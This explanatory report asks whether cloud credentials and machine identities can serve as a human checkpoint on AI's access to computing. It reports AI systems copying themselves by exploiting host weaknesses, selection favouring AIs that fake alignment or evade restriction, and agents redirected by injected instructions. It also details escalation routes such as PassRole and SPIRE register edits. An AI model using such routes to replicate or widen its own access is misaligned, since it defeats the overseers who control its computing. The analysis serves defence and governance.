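# Machine identities and credentials as a human checkpoint on cloud computing

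## What is a machine identity, and how does it give access to computing power?

A machine identity, also called a non-human identity, is an identity that a computer system recognises as belonging to software or a device rather than a person. A credential is data, such as a key, token or certificate, that a person, program or device presents to prove an identity or a right. Together they do for programs roughly what a user name and password do for people. For example, a script that backs up files at night presents a credential to the storage system, and a website presents one to the database it reads from. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of company systems that put the ratio of machine to human identities at 144 to 1.

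Machine identities matter for computing power because so many people now rent it. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google own data centres and rent out the processors inside them, often by the second. The customer's software sends a request and a credential over the internet, and a server starts if the provider's systems accept both.

### One request for a server

Suppose a company trains AI models on AWS. Its scheduling program has more jobs waiting than its machines can handle, so it sends AWS a request to start a new server with eight AI chips.

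AWS first establishes who is making a request, a step called authentication. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, it does this by matching the credential to a "principal", meaning a person or application that the account trusts. AWS's *Error codes for the Amazon EC2 API*, which covers its server-rental service, lists separate codes for a request with no credential, a credential that AWS has no record of and a malformed signature. AWS also refuses a request whose date stamp is more than 15 minutes old, so someone who records a request can't replay it for long.

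The second step is authorisation, in which AWS decides whether an identified caller has permission to do what it requests. AWS compares the details of the request (the action, resource, caller, network address and time) with the policies that apply, which are files listing what an identity may do. By default, users, groups and roles have no permission to create servers, so somebody has to grant it. Even then, AWS refuses a request that exceeds a limit the customer's organisation has set over all its accounts, or that any policy explicitly denies. Policies can also carry conditions. If the company lets its scheduling program start servers only until 31 December, AWS will refuse the same request on 1 January, even though the program's credential is still valid.

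The one large exception is the root user, the identity used to open the account. AWS generally allows any request made with the root user's credentials for resources in that account. All the account's other permissions derive from this root authority.

The remaining checks apply to the account rather than the program. Each account has a quota, which caps how much of a resource it may use. A request that would exceed the quota fails even if the caller has every permission. AWS may also refuse because it has blocked the account, has not finished verifying it, or cannot confirm the payment card. If the request passes these checks and a suitable machine is free, the server starts and AWS begins charging for it.

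Nobody at the company or at AWS looked at the request. People acted earlier, when someone opened the account, gave a payment card, wrote the policy and perhaps asked for a higher quota. A caller can also mark a request as a "dry run", and AWS then reports whether the caller has the necessary permissions, without starting anything. Engineers use this to test their settings, but someone who has found a key could equally use it to check what the key allows them to do.

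### Keys, roles and workload identities

The scheduling program could identify itself in several ways, which differ most in what happens when somebody copies the credential.

The oldest method is to give a program its own account, called a service account, with its own permissions and a fixed key. An engineer creates the account, generates the key and pastes it into the program's settings. On AWS the key has two parts, and the program uses the secret part to sign each request. A plain API key, which gives access to many hosted AI models, is simpler. It is a fixed secret string that the program sends with every call. Either kind of key works for any person or service that has it, until somebody withdraws it. For this reason, NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US standards agency, says that static API keys do not prove identity. Such keys are often left unprotected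 in configuration files and logs. The post also criticizes API keys for giving broad access that can't be narrowed. That is fair for plain keys, but an AWS key carries the permissions of its service account, which can be narrow or broad.

A temporary role lets a program request computing power without using a lasting key for the request itself. The role is a set of permissions that a program can take on for a while. The scheduling program asks AWS for the role, AWS checks that the role's policy allows this caller to use it, and AWS issues credentials that soon expire. A thief who copies these credentials can use them just as the program can, but only until they expire. The program must still prove its identity to obtain the role, and if it does so with a lasting key from a settings file, a thief can steal that key instead.

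Workload identity is an attempt to close that gap by using evidence of where and how a program is running, so no engineer has to give the program a secret. In SPIFFE, an open standard for this purpose, an issuing authority checks properties of the running process and then gives it a short-lived identity document. The scheduling program can exchange that document for temporary cloud credentials and use them to make its request. Otsuka and colleagues point out that this allows thousands of copies of one program to each have its own identity without anyone enrolling them individually.

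They also note a limit of the method, which shows that a trusted process is making the call but not what that process will do next. This limit is tolerable for an ordinary scheduling program, since its code changes only when someone changes it. It is more serious for an AI agent, an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. An attacker can alter the agent's behaviour by slipping new instructions into the text it reads. The agent's container and host stay the same, so its identity document does too.

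### Issuing, scoping and revoking

Control over any of these credentials comes down to three operations.

An issuer is a system that creates, or issues, credentials and whose signature or record other systems trust. A person can have it issue a credential by hand, as the engineer did with the fixed key, but for roles and workload identities, software issues credentials under rules that someone wrote beforehand.

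A credential's scope is the set of actions it permits and the resources it permits them on. The usual rule for choosing a scope, called least privilege, is to give an identity only the permissions its task needs. Scope also matters when a program delegates, meaning it passes some of its authority to another program. Otsuka and colleagues state that each delegation may shrink the set of permitted actions but must never enlarge it. If the scheduling program has the right to start servers in one region, it can give a helper the right to start any servers there, or only small ones, but not the right to start servers anywhere else.

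Revoking a credential makes it invalid before it would have expired, but doesn't stop servers that are already running. AWS checks the credential when a request arrives, and a running server doesn't need a new request to keep running. If the company revokes the scheduling program's key on Tuesday, the program can't start anything new, but the server from Monday keeps running until someone stops it or the provider suspends the account.

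### The argument from control of computing power

This machinery was built to keep intruders out and bills under control, but it also bears on a worry about AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AI systems that spread themselves with little regard for people. Natural selection needs variation, some retention of traits between generations, and different rates of spread, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three conditions. They could copy their own code and allocate computing resources to new AIs of their choosing, while companies drop human checks for the sake of efficiency. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that needs no coordinated grab for power. In their account, AI labour can multiply for the price of the computing it runs on, firms that keep strict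 human oversight lose out to firms that do not, and people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

One reply is that a program stored on a disk does nothing until processors run it, and a large AI model needs many processors. Much of that capacity is rented through accounts that require valid credentials. The people who control the credentials could therefore refuse access, and a system that tried to make many copies of itself would run short of machines.

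Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, present a mathematical model in which people evaluate AI systems and restrict the replication of those they judge to be "self-directed", meaning systems that spend all their resources on their own replication. They explicitly include withholding computational resources as a form of restriction, along with limiting deployment and denying further training. A penalty π, greater than 0 and at most 1, represents all of these. A system that people classify as aligned keeps all its offspring, while one they classify as self-directed keeps only a fraction.

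The results give mixed support for relying on refusal. Human evaluation is imperfect, so selection can favour systems that merely look aligned or that find ways round the restriction. Selection favours genuine compliance only in a middle range, where π is large enough to put self-direction at a disadvantage but not so large that faking or evasion works better. When the restrictions end, the good behaviour that depended on them declines unless people keep rewarding it in other ways. Lo and Zhao also prove that, under the model's assumptions, AI systems that need human help to recover from shared failures cannot drive the human population to zero, because their own numbers collapse as that help dwindles. This limit does not apply to AI systems that can recover unaided. These results are theorems about a model, not measurements, and π combines chips, deployment and training. Applying them to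 cloud credentials requires the further assumption that a credential could serve the function of π.

*The Selfish Machine?*, an earlier answer to Hendrycks by Boudry and Friederich, compares AI systems with domesticated animals. The usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction, and dogs show that selective breeding can produce meekness and obedience. AI systems pass this test because people still decide which ones to build, release and discard, though the paper adds that this does not make them safe. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would "go feral" and Hendrycks's fears would apply. The paper leaves implicit the idea that people might withhold computing time.

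The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under centralised and absolute human control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of their work by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They argue that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever evades it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They also doubt the comparison with livestock, because breeders chose traits that left animals as manageable as before, whereas developers select AI systems for intelligence, which would help a system escape control.

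Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that central control is unnecessary. Thousands of farmers bred the crops of medieval Europe with no common plan, and this was still breeding rather than blind selection. Cloud accounts are fairly similar, since each customer decides for its own account. But the comparison holds only to the extent that customers want to stay in charge, and one careless or malicious account holder among thousands may be enough to start an uncontrolled lineage. Boudry thinks it plausible that AI systems will at some point reproduce in the wild, whether by accident or deliberately, and expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them, but one that doesn't end in catastrophe.

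*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) reports that AI systems have already made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. This is a problem for the argument from computing power, because software that hijacks a machine can use its processors without applying for an account that someone could refuse.

Control of credentials addresses the concern raised by Hendrycks better than the one raised by Kulveit and colleagues. The credential system will refuse a program that tries to expand against its owner's wishes, provided the owner has set it to do so. But a firm that expands its AI workforce because its rivals are doing so will willingly issue the credentials, even though it could refuse.

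### Five conditions for a lasting checkpoint

A human checkpoint is a point at which computing power becomes available, or stays available, only if a person decides that it should. Whether credentials provide one is hard to settle in general terms. Rana and Singh (2026) similarly say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that the line between supervised and unsupervised AI replication will be difficult to govern until someone translates it into measurable thresholds. The claim that credentials provide a human checkpoint can be broken down into five conditions, each of which evidence could disprove.

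1. There is no computing power without a credential. Cloud providers come close to this. AWS accepts some anonymous requests, to its storage service for example, but treats them as exceptions. The condition fails for hijacked machines, and for chips whose owner runs them with no provider in between.

2. A person decides at some level. The decision need not come at every request, and probably should not: NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who face constant requests for approval click "allow" by reflex. It could come when someone opens an account, sets a quota or writes a policy. The condition fails if software can create accounts, identities and permissions with no human decision anywhere above it.

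3. Grants are limited. A credential with no ceiling on amount, type or time turns a single approval into a permanent one. The thing to measure is how much computing the holder can use before a person has to decide again.

4. Withdrawal ends the use. Revocation has to reach the servers that are already running, the copies of the credential that others may hold, and any further credentials that the revoked identity has issued. It also has to do so quickly enough to matter.

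5. All of this holds as volume and AI ability grow. A control that works for a thousand requests a day may lapse at a billion, when no one can read the records. More capable systems may also be better at finding stray keys, or at persuading the people who grant access. This is the hardest of the five to test, because the evidence comes from today's systems and the condition concerns their successors.

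## How many machine identities are there?

A large company probably has between a few dozen and a few hundred machine identities per employee. The evidence doesn't support a narrower range. Published ratios run from 25 to 1 up to 40,000 to 1, and they come from companies that sell identity or cloud security products, for which a high ratio is good advertising. The numbers may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to check how each company arrived at its own.

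### Ratios from surveys

The identity security company CyberArk (2025) reported 82 machine identities for every human, based on a survey by the market research firm Vanson Bourne. The respondents were 2,600 cybersecurity decision-makers in 20 countries and territories, all at organisations with 500 or more employees. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, published the next survey with the same title, *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), which reported a ratio of 109 to 1. Vanson Bourne also ran this survey, in March and April 2026, with 2,930 respondents in the same 20 countries and territories.

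Vanson Bourne keeps the scope and sample comparable from year to year, according to its *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025). But the 2026 sample includes companies with revenue as low as $10.1 million, and few companies that small would have 500 employees. Part of the rise from 82 to 109 may therefore come from a different mix of companies.

ManageEngine (2026), which sells IT management software, surveyed 515 senior identity and security professionals in the US and Canada in October 2025. Its press release describes ratios of machine to human identities "commonly exceeding 100:1" and approaching 500 to 1 in some sectors, but gives no average. Help Net Security's *Identity security planning for 2026 is shifting under pressure*, a news report on the same survey, says that nearly half of the organisations were above 100 to 1, which would put the typical organisation in the sample below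 that ratio.

ITPro's *How the explosion in machine identities is changing cyber defense* credits the security company Obsidian with February 2026 research that found ratios above 100 to 1, approaching 500 to 1 in some sectors, and full automation at 12% of organisations. All three figures match ManageEngine's from the month before, so they probably come from the same survey. NHI Mgmt Group's *Mastering Non-Human Identities* summarises a different Obsidian article that puts the ratio at only between 25 and 50 to 1.

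Surveys like this collect estimates, often from people who don't work directly with the systems. About 86% of Palo Alto Networks' respondents were senior managers or executives. ManageEngine found that 80% of top leaders believed their organisation tracked dormant or ownerless machine accounts, while barely half of practitioners agreed. BetaNews' *Why non-human identities are a security priority* reports data from Silverfort, another vendor, in which only 5.7% of organisations said they could accurately list all their machine identities. (Silverfort's own ratio is 50 to 1.) If that percentage is close to typical, most respondents were estimating a number that their organisation could not count accurately.

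### Ratios from customers' systems

Other companies count records in their own customers' systems. This removes much of the guesswork, but those customers may not be typical of companies in general.

The 144 to 1 ratio that Otsuka and colleagues cite comes from Entro Security, which sells tools for managing machine identities. Entro analysed 27 million machine identities in the first half of 2025, according to Cabra (2025) in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl, Secret Exposure*. If 144 to 1 is the ratio of the totals, the sample included fewer than 200,000 human identities. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives a ratio of 92 to 1 a year earlier. The ratio therefore rose by 56%, but Cabra says the number of machine identities rose by only 44%. If both increases describe the same totals, the number of human identities fell by about 8%. A change in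 Entro's customers seems a likelier explanation than shrinking workforces.

The largest ratio, 40,000 machine identities to 1 human, appears to be an arithmetic error. It comes from a press release by Sysdig (2025), a cloud security company. Sysdig's *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2025) lists an average of 915 users and 41,605 service accounts per customer, which is about 45 to 1. The difference between those two numbers is 40,690, so someone probably subtracted them instead of dividing.

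Even 45 to 1 depends heavily on a few extreme cases. One organisation had more than 1.6 million unassigned service accounts. In Last Week in AWS's interview *The Current State of Cloud Security with Crystal Morin*, Morin, the report's author, blames poor provisioning and says most of these accounts have no permissions. After Sysdig excluded the 11% of organisations with excessive numbers of users or service accounts, the averages fell to 152 users and 5,330 service accounts, or 35 to 1.

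| Source | Machine identities per human | Date | Sample | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberArk | 82 | Published April 2025 | 2,600 decision-makers | Estimates for the whole organisation |
| Palo Alto Networks | 109 | March–April 2026 | 2,930 decision-makers | Estimates, including certificates, tokens and AI agents |
| ManageEngine | "Commonly" over 100, near 500 in some sectors | October 2025 | 515 professionals, US and Canada | Estimates, including bots, certificates and AI agents |
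| Entro Security | 144 | First half of 2025 | 27 million identities at its customers | Records of machine identities |
| Sysdig, press release | 40,000 | March 2025 | Its customers' cloud accounts | Apparently a subtraction |
| Sysdig, full report | 45, or 35 without outliers | March 2025 | Its customers' cloud accounts | Cloud service accounts only |

### Why the counts disagree

Even without the 40,000, the figures differ by a factor of four or more. Much of the difference comes from what each company counts. Palo Alto Networks lists service accounts and AI agents as machine identities, but also secrets, certificates and tokens, which are credentials. One program can hold several credentials, so a backup script with one service account, two keys and a certificate could add one to Sysdig's total and four to a total that includes credentials.

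The correct count also depends on the period it covers. Cloud software often runs in containers, which are packaged programs that start, do one job and disappear. Sysdig found that 60% of containers last a minute or less. Suppose a company starts one such container every minute and gives each its own workload identity. The company would have one identity at any given moment, but 1,440 in a day's records. If it never deleted old records, the total would pass half a million within a year.

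Old records also inflate totals in less extreme ways. Cabra reports that 7.5% of machine identities in cloud environments are between five and ten years old. Security Boulevard's *Sysdig Report Details Scope of Cybersecurity Challenges* (2025) notes that many of the identities in Sysdig's count belong to machines that no longer use cloud services. Cloud providers also create identities for their customers. Corey Quinn, who interviewed Morin, is the only user of an AWS account with 400 roles, most of which AWS services created.

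The count of humans is also unreliable. Microsoft's directory adds a new user whenever a person signs in to another application that relies on it, so in Sysdig's example an employee with access to six Office programs appears as seven users. This lowers the ratio of machines to humans. But nearly 15% of the organisations had no user accounts in the cloud, probably because their staff sign in through an outside service, which Sysdig considers good practice. Those people are missing from the count, which raises the ratio.

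### Testing the growth forecast

Palo Alto Networks' respondents expect machine identities to grow by 77% over 12 months and human identities by 56%. At those rates, a company that starts with 1,000 human and 109,000 machine identities would end the year with 1,560 human and about 193,000 machine identities. It would gain about 84,000 machine identities, but its ratio of machine to human identities would rise only from 109 to about 124.

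The 56% figure for growth in human identities is odd, because companies do not, on average, increase their staff by half in a year. If human identities grew by a more ordinary 3%, the ratio would reach about 187.

The 56% makes more sense if respondents were thinking of accounts, since a person can have many and gets more with each new application. In that case, 109 to 1 is the ratio of machine identities to accounts, and the ratio to people would be higher. Or respondents may have given large numbers whenever they were asked about growth. The previous year's survey suggests this, because CyberArk reported that human and machine identities were both expected to double in 2025. A doubling followed by a 56% rise would triple the number of human identities in little more than two years. If both kinds had doubled, the ratio would have stayed at 82 to 1.

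Another set of answers also casts doubt on the 77%. The research that ITPro credits to Obsidian found that 79% of organisations expected more machine identities in the coming year, but only 16% expected growth of between 50% and 150%. Even if all of that 16% expected 150%, and everyone else who foresaw an increase expected 50%, the average would be only about 55%. An average of 77% would require some organisations to expect far more than 150%.

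The forecasts are therefore decent evidence that security managers expect rapid growth, and poor evidence of how rapid it will be.

### How many of them are AI agents?

According to Palo Alto Networks, 79 of the 109 machine identities per human, or about 72%, belong to AI agents. Respondents expect the number of agents to grow by 85% in a year. They expect other machine identities to grow quickly too, so the agents' share would rise only slightly, to about 76% if the 77% growth forecast for machine identities includes agents.

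The figure of 79 AI agents per human is hard to take literally. It leaves only 30 machine identities of all other kinds per human, whereas the previous survey found 82 in total. Either most of those 82 were already AI agents in early 2025, or the number of other machine identities per human fell sharply in a year when almost everybody reported growth. It seems more likely that many respondents now use "agent" for what they used to call a bot or a script. The survey's category is broad, ranging from tools that summarise meetings to ones that write code and operate other software.

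ITPro mentions Microsoft's prediction that 1.3 billion AI agents will be deployed by 2028. At 79 agents per person, companies employing about 16 million people would account for all of them, and the US alone has roughly ten times that many workers. Microsoft's prediction may be too low, and one agent can have several identities, but the gap between the two figures is very wide.

Counts from customers' systems could instead be too low. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated AI agents as identities in their own right. Ten agents that share one key may look like a single machine identity in the records. Palo Alto Networks may well be right that AI agents are the fastest-growing group, but their present share is close to unknown.

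### Who keeps track of them?

In ManageEngine's survey, only 12% of organisations had fully automated the life cycle of their machine identities, from creation to removal. The other 88% relied on manual or ad hoc processes.

With 100 machine identities per employee, a company of 1,000 people has 100,000 of them. If staff spent five minutes a year on each, the work would take more than 8,000 hours, or about five full-time jobs. Companies that manage machine identities by hand probably don't look at most of them in a given year. Sophos' *State of Identity Security Report 2026* (2026) found that 34% of organisations regularly audit machine identities or replace their credentials, and that 11% do so continually.

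Automation is more common for single tasks, such as renewing the certificates that public websites use to prove their identity. In a Palo Alto Networks survey, 28% of organisations had fully automated these renewals and 43% had partly automated them. The maximum lifetime of these certificates is falling in steps from 398 days to 47. Palo Alto Networks estimates that, for a company with 1,000 certificates, manual work would rise from about 4,000 hours to 48,000. This twelvefold increase looks like the high end, because the shorter lifetime alone would multiply renewals by about eight and a half. But even that smaller increase, to 34,000 hours, would push most companies towards automation.

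A company that automates the removal of unused identities leaves the people at a human checkpoint with fewer to oversee, but automating the creation of identities lets the total grow without anybody deciding that it should.

### How many can start large amounts of computing?

Most machine identities have little to do with the supply of computing power. A website's certificate can't be used to rent a server, and neither can a key that only reads a customer database. Most of the 1.6 million accounts at the outlier among Sysdig's customers couldn't do anything. If a company has 100,000 machine identities, its ratio of machine to human identities is the same whether five of them can start servers with AI chips or 5,000 can.

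None of the figures above is a count of the identities that can start servers. The closest is Cabra's finding that 5.5% of AWS machine identities among Entro's customers have administrator privileges, which would normally include permission to start servers. At that rate, a company with 10,000 AWS machine identities would have 550 with administrator privileges. This is an imperfect substitute because quotas and organisation-wide limits can stop an administrator from starting servers, and a scheduling program can start them without administrator privileges. Cabra also thinks the share is higher elsewhere, because Entro's customers already take the problem seriously.

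Two other figures are less useful. According to CyberArk's survey, 42% of machine identities have "privileged or sensitive access", but this includes access to confidential data. Sysdig found that 60% of organisations had service accounts with administrator access and keys that they did not regularly replace, but an organisation counts towards the 60% whether it had one such account or thousands. Sysdig then divides this 60% by the 8% of organisations with "risky" human users and concludes that machine identities are 7.5 times as risky. This ratio means little because the two percentages use different definitions of risk.

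A direct measurement would count the identities that can start servers, raise a quota, or create other identities that can start servers. It would also record how much computing each could obtain before reaching a limit. A company with three such identities and a quota of 10,000 AI chips has more at risk than a company with 300 identities and a quota of eight chips. Cloud providers could most easily produce these numbers because they already store every account's permissions and quotas.

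## Who issues credentials, and where does a person still decide?

Inside an organisation, people decide who has authority, and software issues nearly all the credentials. The only human approval for a server that starts tonight may be a rule someone wrote two years ago that happens to cover it. Whether this amounts to a human checkpoint depends on who can write such rules, and whether software can write them too.

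### From the root authority to a running program

In the company that trains AI models on AWS, one of the founders opened the account, which gave that founder root authority. Companies usually lock away the root user's credentials once they have created the first administrators. The administrators create roles and write policies, or let other engineers do so. Software then issues credentials to programs that meet the policies' conditions, and the scheduling program uses its credential to start servers.

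| Level | What happens there | When a person acts |
|---|---|---|
| Root authority | Controls the whole account | On opening the account, and in emergencies |
| Administrators | Create roles and identities, and let others do so | At each change, unless a program makes it |
| Policies and registrations | State which programs get which identities and permissions | When someone writes or edits a rule |
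| Issuing software | Checks evidence and signs credentials | Not in normal operation |
| Running programs | Request credentials and use them | Only if a rule demands approval |

The exception for administrators is large, because an administrator can give a deployment tool the right to create roles. The tool can then create new roles without any human action.

Some rules are set by the cloud provider rather than by anyone inside the company. When a customer first enables certain services, Google Cloud creates a default service account. Depending on the customer's settings, it may also give that account the Editor role, which allows it to read and change resources across the project. If an engineer starts a server without naming a service account, the server can use the default one automatically. Google Cloud warns that sharing such a powerful account among several applications is very risky,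 and offers a setting that stops the automatic grant. Turning the setting on doesn't remove the role from accounts that already have it. In a project like this, a person created the account only by enabling a service, and may not have known that doing so would create an identity with such broad access.

### How SPIRE issues an identity

SPIFFE, the open standard for workload identity, needs software to put it into practice. One such program is SPIRE, and SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how it works. A central server holds the signing key and a register of known programs. A helper program runs on every host, meaning every machine on which the company's programs run. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", but it involves no AI.)

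The host first proves what it is. On a rented AWS machine, the helper sends the SPIRE server an identity document that AWS supplies to that machine. The server checks with AWS that the document is genuine, and may look up other details, such as the machine's labels. If everything matches, the server issues an identity to the helper. If no cloud provider can vouch for a machine, the helper can instead use a key in a security chip or a one-time code supplied when someone installs it.

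The server then sends the helper the registration entries that apply to that host. An entry pairs an identity with the properties a program must have to receive it. For example, an entry could assign the scheduler's identity to a program with a certain file path and user ID. The helper requests a signed identity document from the server for each entry and stores the results, so SPIRE normally signs a program's certificate before the program requests it.

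When the scheduling program requests a document, it doesn't present a password or key. The helper identifies the calling process through the host's operating system, looks up that process's properties, compares them with the entries and returns the matching document.

According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, a certificate lasts one hour by default, a token five minutes, and the server's own signing key 24 hours. Renewal repeats the signing step and requires no new decision from anyone.

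A person made the decision here by stating in the register that a program with these properties is the scheduler, but this step can also be automatic. SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* explains that entries can be added by typing a command or by calling the server's programming interface, which any authorised software can do. Istio's *SPIRE*, a guide from a project that manages traffic between programs, recommends automatic registration on Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. An administrator writes one rule, for instance that every new program in a certain area with a certain label gets an identity, and software then adds an entry for each program that matches. Anyone who can start a program in that area and attach the label can therefore obtain an identity for it. If a deployment tool starts the programs, the last human decision was to write the rule.

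The rule or entry can also stay in force after it is no longer needed. An entry has no end date unless someone sets one, and SPIFFE describes the end date as a way to manage data, not a security feature. A program could therefore keep renewing its one-hour certificate for years under an entry that nobody has looked at since it was created. Audit logging is off by default, so a company has to turn it on to trace changes to the register.

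A SPIRE identity does not by itself allow a program to start a server. Otsuka and colleagues classify SPIFFE as production-ready for identity but note that it provides no authorisation. The cloud provider has to grant the permission, and it must first have a reason to trust the identity SPIRE issued to the program.

### How a cloud accepts another issuer's identities

Federation connects SPIRE to AWS by having AWS trust SPIRE as an issuer. The alternative, storing an AWS key next to the program, would bring back the problem that workload identity was meant to solve.

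In SPIFFE's tutorial *AWS OIDC Authentication*, an administrator publishes the SPIRE server's public keys at a web address and registers that address with AWS. The administrator then creates a role, attaches a policy that states what the role may do, and adds a condition naming the SPIFFE identity that may use it. After that, a program with that identity can get credentials without the administrator. It gets a five-minute token from SPIRE and sends it to AWS, which uses the published keys to check the signature. AWS also checks that the token is meant for this purpose and names the permitted identity, then returns temporary credentials for the role. The tutorial's example gives access to stored files, but the same procedure works for a role that can start servers.

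The method is in commercial use. The payments company Square describes in *AWS OIDC Authentication with SPIFFE* how it uses its SPIRE servers to give programs access to AWS roles. OpenAI also accepts SPIFFE tokens, so a program can call its models without storing a long-lived API key.

Google Cloud's documentation describes a similar system. Some outside issuers, such as the code-hosting site GitHub, serve the general public, so Google Cloud lets an administrator write a condition that accepts only chosen identities from the issuer. The administrator can also grant access to a single identity or to every identity with a given attribute, such as "production". A single grant by attribute also covers programs created later, so whoever assigns the attribute at the outside issuer decides which programs get access.

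Federation removes a stored key that somebody could steal, but it also gives the cloud account a second source of authority. If an employee who can edit the SPIRE register enters a new program under the scheduler's name, AWS will find a valid signature and the expected name, and will issue credentials for the scheduler's role. A thief who obtained the SPIRE signing key could get the same credentials. A program can also edit the register if its own entry is marked "admin", which gives it access to the SPIRE server's interface. A company that guards its AWS root user closely but lets dozens of people and tools edit the SPIRE register has left open an easier way into its AWS account.

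### Why the right to create identities matters most

An identity that can create other identities, or choose the permissions of a new server, may be able to obtain almost any permission in the account, while one that can only start ten servers can do limited harm.

A program on an AWS server can use the permissions of the role attached to that server. Someone allowed to start servers and choose their roles can therefore pick a powerful role, run a program on the new server, and do things their own account has no permission to do. AWS gives the example of Alice, who has no permission to use its storage service. If Alice can pass a role with that permission to another AWS service, that service can use the storage on Alice's behalf.

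For this reason AWS requires a separate permission, PassRole, before anyone can attach a role. An administrator can restrict it to approved roles, for example those whose names start with a certain prefix. The administrator can also enter an asterisk in place of the names, but AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* warns that the holder can then attach any role in the account. If the holder can also create roles and set their permissions, it can get around a prefix restriction by giving a powerful new role an approved name.

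Misuse is also easy to overlook, because PassRole leaves no log entry of its own. An investigator has to find the log entry for the server's creation and check which role the server received.

Google Cloud has the same problem with service accounts. It normally requires permission to attach one to a server, but it acknowledges that certain services used to skip this check. A person who can log in to a server can also use the permissions of its service account, and because one account can be attached to many servers, access to the least protected of them is enough. If that account can impersonate accounts in other projects, the person can move from project to project, gaining permissions in each.

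One human approval can lead to thousands of new accounts. For example, a company might create an automation account, the "builder", to set up new projects. An engineer reads through its permissions and approves it. For each project, the builder creates three service accounts: one to start servers, one to read data and one to install software. At 20 new projects a week, it creates 3,120 accounts a year without human review.

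This growth is steady, but it becomes exponential if the company lets each builder create more builders so that teams can set up their own projects. If every builder creates one more each month, the number doubles monthly, and one builder grows to 4,096 after a year. The company's records still contain only one human approval, which formally covers all of them because the engineer approved an account that could create builders.

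The company's quota still caps the computing power that all these accounts can use together, as long as none of them can raise the quota or open new cloud accounts. The 4,096 builders could not start more servers than the first one could have started alone, but they make it much harder to find out who is using the quota and to shut out a program and all its descendants.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six security agencies from five countries wrote, recommends rules that would stop the builders from multiplying like this. AI agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and they should pass on authority without approval only if the grant expires and leaves a record of who gave what to whom. Organisations should also keep a register of approved agents, refuse access to unlisted ones, and regularly compare the register with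 the agents that are running. The register would be of little use in the example if the builders could add entries to it themselves.

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for running AI agents on Kubernetes, Podala Narasimha (2026) similarly argues that a central platform team should own the link between a program and its cloud role. Otherwise, an AI agent that can edit the settings in its own area might give itself wider permissions in the cloud.

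### Why people can't check every credential

People have withdrawn from the lower levels because there are too many credentials to check by hand. A company with 1,000 staff and 109 machine identities per employee, the ratio in Palo Alto Networks' 2026 survey, would have 109,000 identities. If each renewed its credential every hour, software would issue about 2.6 million credentials a day, or 30 a second. SPIRE could handle this easily, since its server by default accepts up to 500 signing requests of each type per second from a single network address. If people spent one second checking each credential, the company would need about 90 people doing nothing else for eight hours a day.

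The figure of 2.6 million requests a day is an illustration. It may be too high, because the survey's count of machine identities includes keys and certificates that last for months, or too low, because software usually renews a short-lived credential well before it expires. Even if the true number were a hundredth as large, no one would read 26,000 requests a day.

Reviewing the identities themselves is more realistic, but at two minutes per identity, each quarterly review would still take about 3,600 hours. Four reviews a year would occupy about nine people full-time.

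Public website certificates are going through the same change. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to shorten certificate lifetimes, which is now pushing companies to automate renewals. The maximum lifetime fell to 200 days in March 2026, and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

These certificates give no access to computing power, but they are an example of a security improvement that removes people from a process. A shorter lifetime limits how long a stolen key is useful. However, renewing a certificate by hand each year also required someone to remember that the website existed, while software will keep renewing the certificate after everyone has forgotten the site.

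### The approvals that remain

People still approve some things one at a time. The main cases are temporary increases in someone's rights, periodic reviews of who has access, and the permission prompts that AI agents show to their users.

A temporary increase in rights lets someone hold powerful rights only while they need them. Google Cloud, for example, can let a user act as a more privileged service account for a short time. This works as a human checkpoint if a second person has to agree to each request. Programs can use the same mechanism. Google Cloud recommends that an application with several parts use a supervisor account, which requests short-lived tokens for the other parts as they need them. This is a sensible way to limit each part's access, but no person takes part in it, so temporary rights are not evidence that a person agreed to them.

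The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want AI agents to get credentials for high-impact actions only at the moment of use. NIST says this just-in-time access is still far from universal. Neither gives figures on how often approvers refuse access.

Access reviews are also difficult because service accounts have no leaving date and often no obvious owner. When an employee leaves, by contrast, the personnel department tells someone to close the account. Google Cloud advises companies to manage each service account together with the program that uses it, and to name a contact person in the account's description. It also offers tools that list unused accounts and permissions. With these, a reviewer can handle the easy cases in two minutes, since most accounts that have done nothing for a year can be safely disabled. The tools help less when an account uses its permissions every day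 but should never have had them, because the reviewer needs to know what the program is for to judge that.

The best measurements are of permission prompts. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who wrote NIST's August 2026 post on AI agents, base their warning about consent fatigue on an existing attack, in which a thief who has someone's password sends repeated login requests to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. Fisher and Galluzzo argue that an AI agent that asks for permission too often has the same effect without any attacker. Besides the occasional bad approval, this will leave a record of consent that makes someone responsible for a decision they never really made.

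Their post offers no data, but the AI company Anthropic has published some. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. This doesn't prove that they approve without reading, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

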